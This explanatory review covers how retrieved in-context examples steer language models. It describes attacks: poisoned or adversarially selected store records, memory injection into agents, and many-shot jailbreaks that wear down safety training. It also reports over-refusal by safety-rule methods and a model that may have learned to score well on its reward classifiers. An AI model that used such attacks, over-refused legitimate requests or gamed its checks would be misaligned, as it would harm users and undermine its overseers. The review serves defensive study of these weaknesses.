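# Can retrieved in-context examples be trusted to steer deployed language models safely?

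## How retrieved examples steer a language model

In-context learning is the process by which a language model adapts to examples in its prompt, the text it receives before replying. The model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, do not change. If a capable model receives four customer complaints, each with a short, courteous answer, and then a fifth with no answer, it will usually answer the fifth in the same style. An input paired with a response to imitate is called a demonstration, or an example.

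Early systems sent the same few examples with every request. That works poorly when requests vary, since an example about a broken kettle does little for a question about a lost parcel. Many developers therefore keep a large collection, the example store, and let software choose from it afresh each time. The software that chooses is the retriever. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, survey this variant and write it compactly. For a new query q\*, the retriever picks k pairs dᵢ = (qᵢ, aᵢ), each a past query with its answer, and the model receives

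(d₁, d₂, …, dₖ, q\*).

The store affects the model's behaviour only through that one sequence of text. This makes the method quick and easy to adjust, and developers use it to steer models toward both safe and useful behaviour. It also means that anyone who can affect what is added to the store or retrieved from it has some influence over what the model does next.

### From a request to a prompt

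Someone first has to add an example to the store. According to Google Cloud's *Example Store overview*, the guide to a commercial example store, a developer who sees a bad response writes an example of the right one and uploads it. The example takes effect immediately, without new code or redeployment.

When a request comes in, software turns it into a query. For a chatbot, the query is usually the user's latest message, perhaps with a turn or two of earlier conversation. An agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a database, may search on something else. For example, one agent in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) plans a car's path and looks for past situations with a similar vehicle state, goal and recent trajectory.

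The retriever then scores the stored examples against the query. BM25, an older formula from search engines, rewards words that the query and the example share, gives rare words more weight than common ones, and corrects for length. It would find almost nothing in common between "my blender died" and "the food mixer no longer turns on". Embedding similarity gets round this. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

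sim(q, d) = e(q) · e(d) / (‖e(q)‖ ‖e(d)‖),

where e(q) and e(d) are the vectors for the query and the stored example. A score near 1 means that the vectors point in almost the same direction.

Neither formula has a term for whether the stored response is correct, who wrote it or when. Many systems also compare the new request only with the input half of each example. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023), for instance, indexes the stored prompts and retrieves the paired responses along with them, so the responses don't affect the ranking. An example with a terrible answer therefore ranks as high as one with the same question and a good answer.

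After scoring, the retriever returns the k examples with the highest scores. In agents, k is often between one and five. Han's system instead adds examples until the next one would exceed a fixed text limit. Simple top-k retrieval scores each example separately, as Luo and colleagues point out, so near-duplicates can fill all k places. Some retrievers avoid this by clustering the store and taking the best match from each cluster, or by choosing each new example in light of those already chosen. With a small store, a developer may skip similarity altogether and fetch every example that matches a filter, an option in Google Cloud's *Retrieve examples*.

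The order of the examples can affect the model's answer, and researchers have no agreed convention for it. *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (Meade, Gella and colleagues, 2023) puts the best match at the start of the prompt, while Han puts it last, right before the new request.

The model then generates its response, and in a chatbot with a fixed store the process stops there. An agent often saves the request and its response as a new example, which it may retrieve for the next similar task. A write gate is a check that decides whether a new example may enter the store. Xiong and colleagues describe it as a function that returns 1 (keep) or 0 (discard) for each finished task. The decision may come from a person, another language model, or a rule that keeps everything.

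### A refund assistant with five stored cases

An imaginary shop refunds faulty goods within 60 days of purchase if the customer gives an order number. Its assistant has five stored cases. A customer writes that a blender bought 40 days ago has stopped working and asks for a refund. The similarity scores are invented.

| Record | Customer's problem | Stored response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Toaster failed after 35 days, wants a refund | Ask for the order number, check the date, then refund | 0.91 |
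| 2 | Blender arrived with a cracked jug | Ask for the order number and a photo, then refund | 0.84 |
| 3 | Kettle failed after 70 days, wants a refund | Explain that the 60 days have passed and offer a repair | 0.79 |
| 4 | Shirt is the wrong size | Refund once the shirt comes back | 0.52 |
| 5 | Parcel has not arrived | Send the tracking link | 0.23 |

With k = 3, the retriever returns records 1, 2 and 3. If the developer follows Han's order, the prompt lists the kettle, the cracked jug and the toaster, followed by the new request. These examples contain two refunds that follow a check and one refusal because of the date. The model is likely to continue with a request for the order number.

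Now suppose someone replaces record 4 with a case about a blender that stopped working after 45 days. Its stored response sends the refund immediately, without an order number, to any card the customer names. The new record scores 0.97, so the retriever returns records 4, 1 and 2. The prompt then contains the cracked jug, the toaster, the altered blender case and the new request, in that order.

This one edit changed the prompt in two ways. It put the bad example right next to the request, and it pushed out the kettle case, the only example in which the assistant declined anything. With k = 4, the kettle case would have stayed. The model's weights and any standing instructions from the shop are unchanged. In a store of thousands of records, a question about a lost parcel would retrieve other records and get the same answer as before the edit, so a tester who tried a random sample of requests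 could easily miss the change.

### Three uses, and who can write to each store

The refund shop has the simplest kind of store of examples, a set of responses that the developer has chosen. Meade and colleagues use the same approach to make a chatbot safer. When their system receives an offensive message, it retrieves curated safe replies to similar messages. The developer's staff and whoever compiled the data they started from have write access to this kind of store. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building on language models, describes a feature of its LangSmith product that automatically generates dataset examples from production traffic. If a developer turns on such a feature, text from ordinary users can also end up in the store.

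An agent's record of its past tasks grows mostly without human authors. It may store a whole task, including the request and the agent's actions, or a lesson distilled from the task. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents a memory service that offers both. The agent searches past episodes by meaning and also reads "reflections" on what worked across several of them. A distilled lesson is not strictly a demonstration, since it has no paired input and response, but it is added to the prompt in the same way.

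Write access to such a store is wide. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, consider agents with one memory shared among all users, where anybody who submits a request may cause a write. An outsider with no account may manage it too. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, separate four routes by which content enters an agent's long-term memory:

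- an explicit instruction to remember something, which may come from a web page or an email that the agent reads;
- a standing policy in the developer's instructions, such as "save relevant information", which the model applies at its own discretion;
- the summary that an agent makes when its working text grows too long or a session ends;
- the agent's own decision to turn a finished task into a reusable procedure.

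Only the first needs an explicit command. For the other three, the model's judgment largely determines what it keeps, and an attacker can target that judgment.

The third use is to supply safety rules learned from past attacks. A separate guard model reads each incoming request and uses retrieved rules to decide whether to let it through. In *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), each rule pairs the conditions for blocking a request with a description of similar but harmless requests. For example, a rule about weapons questions framed as fiction blocks those that ask for operational detail but allows brainstorming about defensive safety protocols. The retriever finds candidate rules by cosine similarity, and a language model discards those that do not apply. Another language model writes the rules from a harmful request and a harmless counterpart, and a conventional program acts as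 the write gate by rejecting duplicates and malformed entries. Attackers therefore supply much of the raw material for the rules but do not write them. *SafeHarbor* (2026) also retrieves safety rules generated from harmful agent behaviour, but Choi and colleagues note that it builds them before deployment, which leaves attackers less room to shape them.

### Poisoned, stale and adversarially selected examples

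A poisoned example is one that an attacker has written, altered or caused to be written. The replaced record 4 is poisoned whether the attacker broke into the database or got the assistant to save the case.

A stale example was right when someone wrote it and no longer fits the task, the rules or the world. If the shop cuts its refund period from 60 days to 30, the toaster case becomes wrong overnight. It still scores 0.91 against the blender request, and the assistant still sees it. The mismatch can also lie in the task. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, stress that guidance useful in one context may do harm in another, and they illustrate the danger with a stored lesson that treats routine cleanup as clearing the whole workspace. Even where that was once acceptable, it is ruinous when a user wants only the temporary files removed. (An agent may also save an honest mistake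 and copy it later. Such a record was never right, so it is not stale, but it needs no attacker either.)

Adversarially selected examples may all be true and current, but the adversary influences which of them reach the prompt. A customer whose blender failed after 70 days could leave out the date and write at length about a crack in the jug, so that the retriever returns cases of damage on arrival instead of the kettle case. An insider could do the same by adjusting the ranking. Checking every record in the store would find nothing wrong. Attackers often combine this method with poisoning, by wording a poisoned record so that it matches the requests they want to affect.

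### What the success rates count

The injection success rate is the share of attempts that get the attacker's content into the store, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. Papers use both terms so loosely that their numbers often cannot be compared directly.

Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts. In 80 the agent stores the planted text, in 40 of those the retriever later returns it, and in 20 of those the agent acts on it. Written as a chain,

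P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(acted on | retrieved) = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2.

The end-to-end attack success rate is 20%. Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the first step, so they would report 80%. *MIND* (2026) uses separate attack success rates for retrieval, for the agent's response once retrieval has happened, and for the whole task; the second would be 50%. Its whole-task rate also counts every incorrect answer as a successful attack, including the agent's ordinary mistakes. Dong and colleagues count only responses that contain the attacker's intended reasoning, on test requests submitted after the injection phase. Choi and colleagues use the term for the share of harmful requests that get an answer, which doesn't involve planted records.

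Definitions of injection rate vary as well. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) counts an injection if even a fragment of the planted meaning survives in memory. It uses "attack success rate" only for success in the session where the attack arrives. It measures later effects separately, by the share of runs in which the attacker's aim is met at least once in a later session and by the share of later tasks on which it is met. A single late success in a run of thirty tasks makes the whole run count as a success on the first measure but adds little to the second.

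### The contrast with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights, and safety training is the fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developer intends. Behaviour learned this way is spread across the weights, so nobody can read it as a list of cases. Retrieved examples are plain text, and Han points out that a developer can look at the handful behind any one answer. They are also easier to change, since this takes only write access to the store, which any user may have in a shared agent memory, rather than access to the model and a training run. A developer can undo a bad fine-tune by training again or going back to an older copy of the model. Deleting a bad record takes moments once somebody has found it, and a store that keeps versions, as LangSmith does after every addition, edit or deletion, helps to show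 when the record was added. But this does not remove new records that an agent has saved under the bad one's influence. Most deployed systems use both methods, adding retrieved examples to a model that has already had safety training.

### The kinds of evidence

Trials with clean stores compare retrieved examples with fine-tuning when nobody is attacking. Theoretical work and single-prompt experiments examine how far examples placed directly in the prompt, without a store, can pull a model away from its safety training. Other researchers vary or corrupt the selection of examples, or attack agents that write their own records. Long simulations follow an agent through many tasks as its errors and outdated records accumulate. Reports from products in use cover real users and attackers, usually with little control over the conditions. Tests of defences measure what a filter or a write gate stops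 and how much legitimate use it blocks.

Most of this work tests only part of the system, often for good reasons. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack into writing, retrieval and use, and runs the later stages separately from the first. This shows which stage failed and keeps the samples large enough, since a model that seldom stores the attacker's text would leave few cases in which to study the later stages. The paper also reports end-to-end rates. Where a study gives only the separate rates, multiplying them can give a very inaccurate estimate of the end-to-end rate, because records that get past a write gate may be easier or harder to retrieve than those a researcher planted.

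## Trials of clean example stores against fine-tuning

The most favourable test of retrieved examples uses a store that nobody has tampered with. In such trials, good examples make a model without safety training much safer, sometimes about as safe as fine-tuning does. Models that have already had safety training gain less, and clean retrieved text makes some of them less safe.

### Safer replies to offensive messages

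In 2023, Meade and colleagues ran an early direct comparison of retrieved examples with fine-tuning. Their store held about 42,000 short conversations from ProsocialDialog, a dataset in which one speaker says something offensive or dangerous and the other replies constructively. They tested three families of models. OPT and LLaMA were base models, trained only to continue text, while Vicuna was trained further on ChatGPT's responses. For each incoming message, the researchers added up to ten examples to the prompt, using one of three methods to choose them. These were random selection, BM25, and embedding similarity, which they call dense retrieval.

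Some test messages came from another part of ProsocialDialog, and others from DiaSafety, a collection of messages that tend to provoke unsafe replies from chatbots. DiaSafety is the more realistic test, because the store contained nothing from it. A classifier labelled each response safe or unsafe. Without examples, 57.8% of the responses from OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion weights, were safe. Ten random examples raised the figure to 68.3%, examples chosen by BM25 to 71.2%, and examples chosen by dense retrieval to 77.6%. More than half of the gain therefore came from having any safe examples, and the rest from picking similar ones.

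The researchers compared dense retrieval with fine-tuning on safe responses, Director and Self-Debias. Director also involves training, but adds a safety classifier that makes toxic words less likely as the model writes. Self-Debias needs no training and uses the model's own ability to recognise toxic text to steer away from it. The table gives percentages for OPT-6.7B on DiaSafety. Perspective is a widely used toxicity scorer, the relevance column is an automatic estimate of how many responses fit the message, and the last column is each method's average win rate in head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-3.5.

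| Method | Safe (main classifier) | Safe (Perspective) | Relevant | Wins on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 57.8 | 74.4 | 88.0 | 42.9 |
| Ten retrieved examples | 77.6 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 69.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 74.2 | 94.5 | 73.5 | 41.9 |
| Self-Debias | 67.2 | 85.3 | 85.4 | 51.8 |
| Director | 79.8 | 97.5 | 72.0 | 43.0 |

Retrieval beat fine-tuning by about three points on the main classifier and lost by about five on Perspective. Meade and colleagues suspect that Perspective is unfair to their method because it scores each response without the message before it. A model with retrieved examples tends to respond to what the user said, and an objection to a slur can look toxic out of context. For example, when one DiaSafety message accused Chinese people of cheating, Director replied only "Your opinion is quite wrong." The model with retrieved examples answered the accusation itself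 and ended with "The Chinese are not all cheaters." This explanation is plausible but untested. Two other toxicity classifiers put retrieval slightly ahead of Director, so the ranking depends considerably on the scorer. Retrieval and fine-tuning seem roughly level here, with retrieval ahead on relevance. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the fine-tuning data included ProsocialDialog and four other datasets, three of them ordinary chat.

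Human raters broadly agreed with the main classifier. On 150 DiaSafety messages, they judged the larger OPT-30B more prosocial with ten retrieved examples in 57% of cases and without them in 14%. The version with examples also beat BlenderBot 3, a chatbot of the same size whose fine-tuning included safe responses, by 62% to 11%. However, the raters often disagreed with one another. Their agreement on the two comparisons was 0.28 and 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

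Meade and colleagues shuffled the safe replies among the retrieved conversations, so that many replies no longer matched the message before them, and safety did not fall. A store of only ten conversations also reduced toxicity substantially. The models seem to pick up a tone, or what the researchers call surface-level patterns, more than a way to handle a particular kind of message. A developer with few examples may therefore still benefit from a store, but it may not teach the model which requests are dangerous.

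A toxicity score is also a narrow measure of safety. In one DiaSafety message, the writer asks whether anyone else wants to die but lacks the motivation. With ten retrieved examples, OPT-6.7B replied that it is good to have a reason to live and added, "I feel like I am a burden." That is an awful thing to tell someone who may be suicidal, but a list of offensive words would not catch it. Meade and colleagues warn that their measures can flag unsafe behaviour but cannot certify a model as safe.

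The conversations in these trials had at most two turns, and the hostile messages came from fixed datasets. Nobody adapted a message to get around the examples or tried to add an example to the store. The most detailed results also come from a base model that gave unsafe replies to four in ten of the test messages, which left a lot of room for improvement.

### Examples in place of instruction tuning

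Han tested whether examples could replace all the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. He gave the untuned Llama 2 13B about nine retrieved examples per request, from a store of 9,716 prompts with responses by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 then compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Llama 2 won 11.4% of the comparisons without examples, 62.9% with random ones and 78.4% with retrieved ones. Llama-2-chat, Meta's fine-tuned version of the same size, won 84.1%. Han estimates that Meta used about three million training examples to fine-tune it.

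These win rates measure helpfulness. For safety, Han shows only one test prompt, in which the user asks for a brutal roast with swearing. The model sometimes declined and sometimes insulted the user, as did the 70B version. Of the five best matches in the store, two were risky requests that GPT-3.5 had refused, and three were harmless requests with normal answers, including one that asked the assistant to act as a Linux terminal. Han conjectures that this mixture caused the inconsistent behaviour. If so, a clean store can have this problem without any attacker. Each stored response was reasonable for its own prompt, but the retriever combined refusals and compliant answers as examples for a request where only one of the two was right.

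More capable models and longer conversations exposed other weaknesses. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL, a recipe that puts the same three examples and a short set of rules before every request. The paper used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a language model grades out of ten. With URIAL, the base version of Llama 3 8B scored 6.84 on the first turn and 4.65 on the second. Meta's fine-tuned version scored 8.29 and 7.42. Adding more high-quality examples helped, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30.

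The official fine-tuned models were trained on far more data, so Zhao and colleagues also gave both methods the same examples, from 3 up to 4,000. With high-quality data, first-turn scores were almost identical. On the second turn, fine-tuning was clearly better, and the models with in-context examples did worse than base models with none. The researchers think these models overfit to the style of the examples, which were all single exchanges. Using two-turn examples partly reversed the decline. In a separate test with URIAL, such examples raised the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.44. MT-Bench doesn't measure safety, but the result is a reason for caution about Meade's short conversations, because a safe tone might also fade once a conversation no longer resembles the examples.

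Zhao and colleagues also repeated the shuffling test, but got a very different result. When they paired each answer in a set of six examples with the next question, the first-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 7.81 to 2.13. A model can evidently still learn to be polite from mismatched examples, but they severely impair its ability to answer the question.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, took the URIAL prompt apart. It has a format (markers that separate the query from the answer), a system prompt (general instructions to the model) and the three examples. They tried every combination on base Llama 2 models, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 on safety and other qualities. These are some of the results for the 7B model:

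| Parts of the prompt | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.12 | 1.61 |
| Format only | 1.47 | 2.68 |
| System prompt only | 2.92 | 3.11 |
| Examples only | 4.17 | 4.36 |
| System prompt and examples | 5.00 | 4.25 |

The examples produced most of the effect. In the 7B and 13B models, adding the system prompt to the examples made the answers safer but a little less helpful. The 70B model showed no such trade-off. The format alone lowered the safety score, probably because it helped the model interpret harmful requests that it would otherwise have answered with repetitive nonsense. Base models are hard to test for safety because a model can look safe simply by being incompetent.

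In *Take Off the Training Wheels!* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), examples raised the same 7B base model's safety score from 1.05 to only 1.98 on prompts from the same benchmark. This is far below the earlier perfect 5.00 and suggests that safety training may still be necessary. Llama-2-chat, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored 5.00. Examples worked much better in Llama 2 13B, which scored 4.09. Mistral 7B scored 3.03 with examples, compared with 2.00 for its supervised fine-tuned version. The two teams used different examples and different versions of GPT-4 as judge, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap between 1.98 and more than 4 suggests that the score depends heavily on which three examples a developer writes.

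Liu and colleagues also noticed that examples mainly affect the start of a response, so they removed the examples after the model had written ten tokens (words or parts of words). To preserve the examples' influence, they copied some of the model's internal activity from the earlier stage. This raised Mistral's safety score to 4.34 but left Llama 2 7B at 2.09. They concluded that in-context learning provides "relatively basic safety alignment", better than supervised fine-tuning but worse than reinforcement learning. Their conclusion about supervised fine-tuning is based only on Mistral.

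### Models that already have safety training

A deployed model usually refuses most openly harmful requests before a developer adds any examples, and clean examples may strengthen or weaken that protection. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) put three fixed examples before harmful requests in which the user tries to trick the model, for instance by asking it to play a character without morals. The examples were either ordinary questions with helpful answers or harmful questions with refusals. They followed either a role prompt, which told the model that it was a safe assistant, or a task prompt, which told it that its task was to give safe responses. Both were system prompts.

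Under the role prompt, refusal examples raised Qwen-7B-Chat's share of safe responses from 94.6% to 99.1%. Under the task prompt, ordinary examples lowered it from 96.5% to 75.3%. The researchers explain the difference by saying that examples reinforce a role but distract the model from a task. The experiment is weak evidence for this explanation, because both prompts told the model to refuse harmful requests and only one wording of each was tested. The difference may come from the particular phrasing.

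The benefit under the role prompt was also small. Across four test sets, ordinary examples improved the four standard models by less than one percentage point on average. A fifth model, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, got worse on all four sets, and including it makes the average a loss of 0.6 points. Refusal examples harmed Qwen3-8B even more, cutting its share of safe responses under the role prompt from 90.8% to 77.6% on one test set. This result deserves a follow-up on larger reasoning models, because developers now deploy many reasoning models and all the models in the trial had 8 billion weights or fewer.

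In another 2026 experiment, *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel added harmless examples to prompts that already contained harmful ones. The harmless examples made two models less likely to comply with a harmful request, made no clear difference to a third and slightly raised compliance in a fourth.

Neither experiment used a retriever. The closest large trials on safety-trained models retrieved documents instead of examples. Documents give the model no response to imitate, but they do put clean, relevant text before the request. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models more than 5,000 harmful questions, with and without five Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved by BM25. Eight of the models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. For Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.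 Some paragraphs contained harmful information, but the share was still 7.9% when all five were safe. With safe paragraphs, GPT-4o's share rose from 3.6% to 11.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

An and colleagues read a sample of these answers to see how safe text had led to unsafe output. Sometimes the model repurposed the information, as when it turned a document about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added harmful details from its training, although its instructions were to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training had not prepared the models for summarising sources. The instructions also differed between the two conditions, so the paragraphs may not be the only cause of the unsafe output.

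A later experiment separated some of these causes. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves instead of relying on a retriever. They gave five open models documents that contained the harmful answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, random harmless documents, or no documents. All five models were least safe when the documents contained the answer. Documents that were only on topic left three models about as safe as usual or safer, but made Qwen 2.5 7B less safe and Phi-4 slightly less safe. Random documents gave the safest results, which suggests that a longer prompt is not dangerous in itself. But Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish between a model that is unwilling to help and one that cannot find the answer in its documents, and some of the safe results with random documents may have occurred because the documents lacked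 the answer.

These results apply only partly to example stores because a stored refusal, unlike an encyclopaedia article, is an example of how to respond. But they do show that text that is harmless in itself can weaken a model's refusals. Similarity retrievers are also designed to select on-topic text, so they will rarely return the random text that proved safest.

The most direct recent comparison with fine-tuning tests stored safety rules. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compiled 107 rules from industry standards and academic benchmarks, and let Qwen3 models look them up with a search tool when a request seemed risky. They also measured how often the models refused legitimate requests, known as over-refusal. The figures below are averages for Qwen3-8B over five safety test sets and five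 over-refusal test sets. STAR-1, an existing method, fine-tunes a model on worked reasoning about safety rules.

| Method | Safe responses to harmful requests (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 68.9 | 5.1 |
| One-sentence safety reminder | 84.2 | 12.7 |
| Rule lookup, no extra training | 96.6 | 22.7 |
| STAR-1 fine-tuning | 91.2 | 18.9 |
| Rule lookup after training to use it | 99.0 | 4.3 |

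Without extra training, rule lookup was safer than STAR-1 but refused more legitimate requests. It refused 72% of the hardest set of harmless requests that look risky, compared with 15% for the unmodified model. The researchers found that the model tended to match a request to a forbidden category even when the rule did not apply. Fine-tuned models also made this mistake. A version of STAR-1 with additional harmless training data declined to answer "How do I beat my wife in checkers?", reasoning that the question might be a form of harassment.

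Combining the two methods gave the best result. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to decide when to look up a rule and whether it applied, over-refusal fell slightly below that of the unmodified model. The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain because the same family of safety classifiers supplied the training reward and evaluated the final answers, so the model may have learned to score well on those classifiers as well as to make better judgments.

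## Theory and experiments on examples that override safety training

Harmful examples are a harder test of safety training than clean ones. In single-prompt experiments, researchers fully control the number, content and order of the examples. These experiments led to the discovery of the many-shot override, in which a long run of harmful demonstrations leads a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The prompts often contain a hundred examples or more, whereas a store usually returns three to ten, so judging which findings apply to retrieval requires some theory.

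### Examples as evidence

The influential paper *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) treats in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference, the standard way of revising probabilities as evidence comes in. The documents a model reads in training follow patterns. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, the model has to infer from the opening what kind of document it has, which the paper calls a latent concept. It has to do the same with a prompt full of examples. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the most likely continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish", because the earlier sentences fit the concept of stating someone's nationality.

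For a set of separate concepts, the account is

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the concepts. Each new example multiplies the weight of a concept by the probability that the concept gave to that example. If one concept predicts the examples better on average, its lead grows exponentially and the others fade away. Prompts are odd documents, since a real biography would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that an idealised model still finds the right concept if each example carries more information about it than the awkward joins between examples obscure. Longer examples help, because they contain more information per join.

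This proof concerns models fresh from their first training. To extend it to safety, suppose there are just two concepts, an assistant that answers anything and an assistant that refuses harmful requests. Safety training sets the starting odds between them, called the prior, and each harmful demonstration shifts the odds:

odds after N examples = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × L_N.

Here each L is a likelihood ratio, the probability of that example under the permissive concept divided by its probability under the refusing one.

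In an example with invented numbers, the permissive concept starts with a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and each harmful demonstration doubles the odds. Six demonstrations raise the probability to 39%, seven to 56% and ten to 91%. If more safety training cuts the starting probability a hundredfold, to 0.01%, passing 50% takes 14 demonstrations instead of seven. The extra training makes the model far safer when there are no demonstrations, but it only doubles the number an attacker needs.

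Real models respond less steeply. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, let the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples:

log odds = b + γNʳ, with r between 0 and 1.

The constant b is the logarithm of the prior odds, and γ is the strength of the evidence. The permissive concept becomes more likely than not once the number of examples passes N\* = (−b/γ)^(1/r), where the log odds are zero. With r = 0.5 and the other invented numbers unchanged, N\* is about 44 examples for the 1% prior and about 177 for the 0.01% prior. Safety training is therefore more valuable when evidence accumulates more slowly, because lowering the prior from 1% to 0.01% now quadruples the number of examples needed. But N\* is finite for any prior above zero, so if this formula holds at every length, safety training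 can delay an override but cannot rule it out.

### How well the account fits real models

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with checks on two other models of similar size. They asked the model yes/no questions about whether it would say a given statement. The demonstrations gave the answers of a psychopath, a narcissist or another character that safety training discourages, and the researchers recorded the probability that the model would answer a new question as that character would. This probability rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, all within 128 examples.

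The researchers also used activation steering, which changes the prior directly by adding a vector to the model's internal activity. Steering towards the character shifted the whole curve left, so fewer examples were enough, and steering away shifted it right. The predicted and observed crossing points had a correlation of 0.97. This is stronger evidence than a well-fitting curve alone, because steering alters the model without altering the examples, and the two effects added up as the formula requires. However, they fitted the constants to averages of the model's behaviour, and the data they held back differed from the fitted data only in steering strength. The experiment therefore does not show that anyone could predict the crossing point for a new behaviour before measuring it.

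Safety training may change only the prior. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the estimated prior on harmful behaviour, but with enough examples, harmful behaviour still dominated the estimate in both versions. This suggests that tuning made the behaviour less likely at the outset without making it harder to bring back.

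Arora and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial text from five known sources, then fine-tuned them to favour one. A little fine-tuning changed the prior a lot but barely affected the models' knowledge of the other sources. Heavier fine-tuning did suppress that knowledge, though larger models needed more fine-tuning for this to happen. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, affected more of the knowledge than ordinary supervised fine-tuning did. Safety training therefore seems able to change more than the prior, though it may change little else at the amounts developers have typically used.

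A good fit also doesn't prove that models are Bayesian. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion weights, Arora and colleagues' Bayesian formula had an average relative error of 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve with no Bayesian interpretation and 0.168 for a plain power law. The Bayesian formula was best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but only on the artificial text.

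Experiments provide direct evidence against the strict version of the theory. An exact Bayesian learner should make the same prediction for any order of the examples if the order carries no information, but Xie and colleagues noticed order effects even in their artificial setting. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested a related condition, that a model's predictions should not drift as it generates more data of its own, and found that it held over short sequences but failed over longer ones. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but argues that a model can still stay close to it on average. That is not always enough for safety, because an attacker can choose the order that works best, and the order effects in safety experiments are large.

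### The power law in the number of examples

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed the override in Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all leading models at the time. On yes/no tests of malign personality traits, about 128 demonstrations were enough to make all five models adopt the harmful behaviour. On requests about violence, deception and other misuse, five demonstrations had no effect on Claude 2.0, but with 256 it consistently gave harmful responses. The success rate was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

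Anil and colleagues found that success followed a power law,

−log p = C n^(−a) + K,

where p is the probability of a harmful response and n is the number of demonstrations. C sets the starting difficulty, a sets how fast the model learns from the examples, and K limits how high p can go. The researchers call C the intercept and a the slope, because the formula with K = 0 is a straight line when both −log p and n are on logarithmic scales. Tasks unrelated to safety, such as trivia and logic questions, followed the same kind of curve. This suggests that the override uses the same ability that makes ordinary examples useful, and a developer may find it hard to remove one without damaging the other.

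The table shows invented values with K = 0 and natural logarithms. The first column of probabilities is the starting case, the second doubles C, and the third halves a.

| Examples | C = 8, a = 0.4 | C = 16, a = 0.4 | C = 8, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | below 0.001% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 32 | 14% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 256 | 42% | 18% | 7% |
| 1,024 | 61% | 37% | 14% |

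In the starting case, p is about 0.0003 with one example, 0.14 with 32 and 0.42 with 256. Doubling C raises the number of examples needed for p = 0.14 from 32 to about 181, which delays the override but doesn't prevent it. Halving a instead gives the same protection as doubling C at 32 examples and much more beyond that, but p still rises as examples are added. Training could stop the override at every length only by bringing a down to zero or raising K. With K = 3, for instance, p could never exceed 0.05.

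These percentages are easiest to interpret for yes/no answers. For longer replies, Anil and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which is tiny even when the model is almost certain to comply in some wording. They also averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over many requests, which can hide a few requests that succeed much earlier. The curve is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for estimating the share of attacks that will work. They measured that share with a separate classifier that detected refusals.

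### What further training changed

Anil and colleagues found that more safety training made models less likely to misbehave without examples, but additional examples kept weakening their refusals. They tracked the curve during ordinary supervised fine-tuning and during reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses and training rewards the better ones. Both methods raised C, but a stayed largely the same.

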